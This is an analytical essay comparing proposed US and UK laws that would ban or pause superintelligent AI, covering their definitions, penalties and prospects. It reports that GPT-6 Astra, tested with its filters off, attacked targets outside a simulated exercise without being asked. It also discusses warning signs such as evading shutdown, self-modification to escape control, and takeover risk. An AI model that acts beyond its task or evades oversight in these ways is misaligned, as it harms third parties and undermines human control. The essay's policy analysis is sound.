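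Sanders and Casar described a higher threshold when they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their announcement, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard also reports that, under the House bill, a system must surpass human abilities across most fields. Under this version, a machine that equalled people at all 100 kinds of work and surpassed them at only 30 would be an AGI but not superintelligent.

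The announcement also dropped the word "undermining". That was wise, because a program that writes persuasive propaganda could be said to undermine a government without being able to overthrow it.

The new wording still covers much of what people call AGI. It doesn't specify which humans the machine must exceed. If they are average adults, a system only slightly better than average in 51 fields out of 100 is superintelligent. If they are the best people alive in each field, the bill covers a far more powerful machine, close to the one in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 press release. OpenAI's charter has the same ambiguity. It defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most valuable work, which is nearly the same as the bill's definition of superintelligence, so a prosecutor could offer the charter as evidence that the company was attempting what the bill forbids.

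### Dangerous abilities

The bill would also ban some systems that are far from superintelligent. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, nobody could develop, deploy, possess or fund a superintelligence, or any system that shows warning signs of one. The signs include evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and recursive self-improvement. Casar described recursive self-improvement as critical in a press call. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains it as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

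This is close to Katalina Hernandez's proposal to ban precursor capabilities, and it is where the bill comes closest to banning AI that already exists. In the announcement, Sanders and Casar said that AI models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI, which supports the objection in Reason that AI in use already has the forbidden traits.

How many existing systems would be illegal depends on what counts as showing a sign. A program that tests a bank's defences with the bank's permission needs the same capabilities as one that robs it. If the law forbids any system *able* to carry out an unauthorised attack, it forbids the testing program. If it forbids only systems that attack without instructions, the program is legal until it has already carried out such an attack. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the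 bill wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That seems right, but the most capable ones could still be prohibited.

The bill would have officials supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might be allowed to repair a model instead of destroying it. Researchers have often found that further training brings back abilities developers thought they had removed, so this compromise would be sensible only if removal became more reliable.

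### The pause and the new department

The Standard reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems, and companies couldn't deploy any they hadn't already released.

People could therefore keep using the chatbots they had. But a ban on modifying a system also stops its developer from retraining it to fix a fault. If a company discovered during the pause that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, it might have to choose between leaving the chatbot as it was and withdrawing it. Legislators could solve this by exempting safety repairs, although they would need to say who decides whether a change is a repair or an upgrade.

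Lantern, the invented chatbot company, could go ahead with its planned training run of 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. But the department's secretary would adjust the threshold each year. If training methods became three times as efficient in a year, the secretary would have to lower it to about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the pause would then cover a second run of the same size.

The length of the pause is hard to predict because it depends on hiring. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its agencies within about three months of the law that created it, but those agencies already had staff. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to recruit people whom AI companies pay extremely well. A president who disliked the pause would have to build up the department to end it, and one who wanted the pause to be permanent could leave posts empty.

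After the pause, companies would need government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide. The department could order a dangerous system taken offline, altered or disabled. The ban on superintelligence, unlike the pause, would be permanent.

### Prison and the "corporate death penalty"

Tom's Guide reports that certain company decision-makers, and people outside companies, could get up to 20 years in prison for recklessly violating the law. HK01 adds that other employees would face a ten-year ban from the industry. The recklessness standard would also cover a laboratory that ignored obvious warnings and built superintelligence by accident, although prosecutors would have to prove what the warnings were.

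Sanders' office compares the sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison fits one federal offence, helping a terrorist group or a state sponsor of terrorism with a nuclear weapons programme. Anyone who builds an atomic weapon without authority faces at least 25 years in prison.

A company that broke the law would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk explains that the company would have to dissolve, give up its charter and permanently stop doing business. It could also lose its intellectual property and other assets.

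American banks already face a similar penalty. Under a 1992 law, regulators can revoke the charter of a bank convicted of money laundering. In 2012 HSBC admitted to failures that had let drug cartels launder money, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution in return for a large payment, partly because officials worried about the effect on the financial system. A government might be just as reluctant to dissolve an AI company whose software ran in hospitals and whose shares were in millions of pensions. The threat of prison would probably be more credible, because a court can jail an executive without shutting down the company's software.

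### A threat to the British state

Section 3 of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's British bill, defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can cause serious damage to national security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" certain human authorities (the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police). The definition doesn't mention the system's intelligence. Pinsent Masons quotes almost identical wording from the bill that Sobel presented.

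This avoids arguments about whether a machine is generally intelligent, but it covers some machines that few people would call superintelligent. The draft defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers haven't fully specified. A swarm of military drones that learned to defeat a battalion might qualify, even if it couldn't read or do arithmetic. Because the prohibition binds the Crown, the Ministry of Defence would have to check its weapons against the definition. This is both a problem and a strength, since exempting the government would leave out one of the richest customers for dangerous AI.

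The word "can" makes this a rule about ability, so a developer couldn't escape it by showing that a system had always been friendly. Dean Ball described to Max Tegmark a machine that would write better code than anyone alive. That machine might be superintelligent under section 3 because of the cyberattacks it could carry out. But a jury would have to judge how much damage it could do to a state that was trying to defend itself, and there is no accepted test for that.

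### Crimes before the machine exists

ControlAI tried to make the ban apply long before anybody had to answer that question. Section 7 makes it an offence to intentionally engage in activities designed to develop a superintelligence, or to help develop one. It is also an offence to act with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. The draft then lists three kinds of precursor.

| Precursor | What it covers at first | What the law would do |
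|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Make the main suppliers keep registers of their customers and report suspicious use |
| Skills | Cyberattacks, manipulating people, obtaining money, and developing dangerous technology, each with little human direction | Require developers to take precautions against improving them |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Forbid it outright |

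The Home Secretary could add others. The UK draft sets no numerical limit on computing power, unlike the American bill and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors would use information about computing power to decide where to look.

The rule on skills is much stricter than it appears in the table. A developer who only fails to take the official precautions faces a fine. But section 7 also treats activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill as activities designed to help develop a superintelligence, which carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. If a London start-up trained a program to run online shops without supervision and pay for its own servers out of the profits, the company would be deliberately improving an AI system's ability to obtain money, so on a literal reading its founders could go to prison for life. It would be no defence that they meant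 to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or were doing research for another purpose. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result, as the US Supreme Court did for Carol Anne Bond, but a lawyer advising investors would not want to rely on that.

Recklessness would also be easier to prove than in most English criminal law. A developer would be reckless if there was a substantial risk and a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have stopped, even if the developer never thought about the risk. In 2003 the House of Lords abandoned a similar test for criminal damage, in the case of two boys aged 11 and 12 who set fire to newspapers behind a shop and burned down much more than they expected. The old test was unfair to children because it judged them by the standard of a reasonable adult. Comparing a developer with someone of the same expertise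 removes much of that unfairness.

The court would presume a substantial risk if the developer's work had materially improved a precursor skill. For instance, if Lantern trained its office assistant to write better programs, the assistant might also become better at breaking into computers. That improvement would trigger the presumption. If Lantern had also ignored official precautions, such as filtering its training data, the court could treat the company as reckless unless Lantern produced evidence to the contrary. A company that had taken precautions and reported the unexpected ability could benefit from a self-reporting scheme, which the draft requires the Home Secretary to set up within six months.

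Automating AI research also carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, but the offence applies only if an AI system influences the direction of the research and no person has specified or approved its plans before each important stage. A laboratory could therefore avoid the offence by having its AI propose every experiment and paying someone to approve them all. For precursor skills, the draft prevents this by disregarding human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". The section on research has no such wording, though Parliament could easily add it.

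### Inspectors and fines

Under the British draft, inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems. They could also forbid a company to watch the tests or keep the detailed results. This secrecy is one of the draft's better ideas, because a company that doesn't know the test questions can't train its system to pass or fail them.

The Home Secretary could order a company to suspend an activity that seemed likely to break the law. If a precursor skill approached a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could also issue a renewable emergency direction for up to six months, even if the company had done nothing wrong. This power suits a field in which abilities can appear by accident, but it also gives one politician a great deal of discretion over a very valuable industry.

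A court could fine a company convicted of the main offence £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was more. For Lantern, which earns $10 billion a year, that would be $1 billion, or 5 per cent of the $20 billion it might spend on a large training run. If the offence continued, the court could add up to about $1.4 million a day. It would also have to confiscate the model and normally have it destroyed. Losing a model that cost $20 billion to train would deter Lantern more than the fine.

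The law would not apply to work done wholly abroad, even by a laboratory that had moved from Britain. It could still cover a laboratory that designed a model in London and trained it in Iowa, because the laboratory would have done a substantial part of the technical work in Britain. ControlAI presents the bill as a first step towards an international agreement, which the Home Secretary would have a duty to seek.

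### Two earlier definitions

Sobel and ControlAI had already tried to put superintelligence into British law through an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports that more than ten MPs from several parties supported the proposal, which would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. Under the amendment's definition, a superintelligent system can threaten national security without human direction, escape human supervision and "upend international stability".

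A system has to be able to do all three, so one that could cripple the British government but had no effect on other countries might not qualify. Lawyers could also argue for months about what it means to upend international stability. Sobel's bill is easier to apply because it drops the international stability condition and names the institutions it protects. The vagueness would do less harm in an emergency power, where a mistake would shut down a data centre for a time, than in a criminal law, where a mistaken conviction could put an engineer in prison for life.

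Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. According to Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that can operate by itself for long periods in open-ended environments, matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and could potentially modify itself to get around human control. Sanders' office used wording close to the second criterion a year later, so his drafters may have borrowed from the bill. But Sanders' summary left out the requirements for long independent operation and self-modification, so it covered many more systems.

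Hawley's bill would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to hand over code, data and trained models to the Department of Energy for testing, but it would not ban superintelligence. A developer that refused would be fined at least $1 million a day. A year of minimum fines would total $365 million, less than 4 per cent of Lantern's revenue, so a richer company might prefer to pay. Officials would also have to draw up plans for extreme cases, including possible nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

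### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his bill, so the model is a natural test case. Its published results are uneven. Its score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, it scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Few mathematicians could come near that score. Yet even a newer version of Astra did not meet the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

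The results on hacking are the most relevant to both bills. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise without being asked, by tampering with software those targets relied on. The Next Web reported this in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), and gave a figure of 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, an inspector would see at least one such attack in ten independent runs about 97 per cent of the time with Astra, but less than half the time with Sol.

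| Definition | What the system must be able to do | What the law would do | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | Match or exceed people in most domains, work alone for long periods and potentially modify itself to evade control | Test it | Unclear, because no published test covers most domains |
| Kill switch amendment | Compromise national security, escape oversight and upend international stability | Allow a minister to shut down data centres in an emergency | Probably not covered, because hacking alone wouldn't meet all three conditions |
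| UK bill, September 2026 | Seriously damage British security by defeating or getting round the authorities | Ban it | Possibly covered, if the simulated attacks would work against real defences |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | Match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, perhaps after an easy modification, or disempower humanity | Ban it | Probably covered |
| Sanders and Casar's announcement, 23 September | Exceed people in most domains, or destroy or disempower humanity | Ban it | Unclear, because it depends on which people and which domains |

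The change of wording between 3 and 23 September may therefore have kept Astra from counting as superintelligent. It would not rule out prosecution, because the bill separately bans systems that show warning signs of superintelligence, and an unrequested cyberattack looks very much like one. OpenAI could answer that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. But the institute got its result by switching off a filter, and a law that covered systems "easily modified" to become dangerous would probably cover Astra despite the filter. For the leading models of 2026, the list of dangerous abilities matters more than the definition of superintelligence.

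### Lost benefits

Critics also object that a ban would do more harm than good. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2019 that precautionary limits on AI lead to slower growth, higher prices and fewer social benefits. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, President Trump said in a speech to the United Nations that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", Common Dreams reports. In Executive Order 14409, his administration also rejected compulsory licences for new models.

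Many scientific models are small enough to fall outside the American pause. ESM3, a large model for designing proteins, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the threshold. The pause would affect the general models that can read papers, write programs and plan experiments, and it might affect some biological research. In 2025 researchers in California used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Doctors may one day use such viruses against antibiotic-resistant infections. The press release of 3 September mentions new viruses only as evidence that AI could help make biological weapons.

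A rough calculation shows how much the case for a pause depends on the estimated risk from AI. Suppose a two-year pause delays a drug that would save 50,000 lives a year, so 100,000 more people die, but also removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. If that risk is 0.01 per cent, which was Ball's estimate for a takeover that kills large numbers of people, the pause saves an expected 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people, and the critics are right by a small margin. At Tegmark's 90 per cent, it saves an expected 720 million, and the drug would have to save thousands of times as many lives to change the result. The fraction of risk that a pause removes is even harder to estimate than the risk itself, and it could be close to zero if the research moved to China.

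Sobel told the Commons that AI promises a great deal for science and medicine, but that superintelligence would be "not a tool that we can leverage but an entity in its own right". Sanders also acknowledged AI's value in research and healthcare, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, and he told reporters that he would rather be called an alarmist than be "asleep at the wheel". He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, that Washington should negotiate with China as Reagan did with Gorbachev. These are good answers to objections to a ban on superintelligence, but they don't justify the pause on lesser systems, which would cause most of the immediate losses. The best case for the pause is that nobody knows which of those systems will turn out to be dangerous.

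A few people support the bill even though they would lose their current work under it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

### Vagueness and the British government's refusal

TechRadar notes that computers have long been better than people at certain tasks, so regulators would have to decide when improvements across a wide enough range of tasks become unacceptable. Sanders and Casar answer that scientists would advise the new department and help write its rules. That would work for licences, but less well for a crime punishable by 20 years in prison, because developers need to know in advance what is illegal.

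American drug law offers a partial solution. Chemists used to evade it by inventing drugs that were not on the official list, so Congress let the Attorney General add a drug temporarily without waiting for the full procedure. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). An AI department could likewise publish a list of forbidden abilities, with a test and a threshold score for each, and update it as systems changed. The list would give developers fair warning of what was banned. But two laboratories may test the same model and get different scores, whereas a chemist can identify a listed drug with near certainty.

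The British government's simpler objection was that a ban was not the "right approach", Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* on the day Sobel presented his bill. Ministers were, however, exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Sobel's definition is already about national security, so he and ministers disagree mostly about whether to forbid the work in advance. He argued that no company or government knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and if he is right, a narrower measure would also have to stop the work.

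### Jobs in the argument and in the law

Neither bill uses job loss to define superintelligence. The British definition includes the word "displace", but it refers to displacing the authorities, and the system must also endanger national security. Neither the press release of 3 September nor the announcement of 23 September mentions jobs.

Sanders had used the argument before. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, the summary of his March bill, includes among the findings Elon Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs". By October he was accusing technology leaders of wanting machines to succeed humanity as a species. He did so in a column in The Atlantic, summarised in Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), in which he also objected to Musk's comparison of people to the small program that starts up a computer. In a speech reported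 in early December, he named job losses as one of several harms, along with threats to health and to humanity's future.

Of the three bills, only Hawley's mentions jobs in its legal text. It counts serious harm to labour markets as an "adverse AI incident", which officials have to assess, but causing such harm would not make a system illegal.

A ban on superintelligence can protect some jobs as a side effect. Suppose Lantern built a machine that did every kind of office work exactly as well as the average employee, at a tenth of the cost. The machine would be illegal under the summary of 3 September, because it matches people across a broad range of tasks, but it would not be a superintelligence under the wording of 23 September, because it doesn't exceed them. The British definition would also allow it, unless it endangered the state. Office workers are the people most likely to notice the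 change in the US wording, which Sanders and Casar may have made to answer critics or to make the bill clearer.

### What became of the bills

Sobel's bill had not become law by December 2026. Pinsent Masons notes that private members' bills, which MPs introduce without the government, very rarely become law. The government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, and a single MP can often block such a bill on a Friday afternoon by shouting "object". ControlAI is also working with legislators in other countries, so the bill may have more influence as a model for them than as a British law.

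The American bill went to committee in both houses, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It had little chance under Republican control. HK01 reports that the Democrats won both houses on 3 November. The next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original backers, urged her party to make the pause and the ban priorities from the first day of the new Congress.

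Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Sanders will have to reintroduce his, which he plans to do in January, according to TechRadar. If Trump vetoed it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which would mean winning over many Republicans. Hawley might be an obvious Republican to ask, but his own milder bill had only two co-sponsors, one from each party, and has never been debated on the Senate floor.
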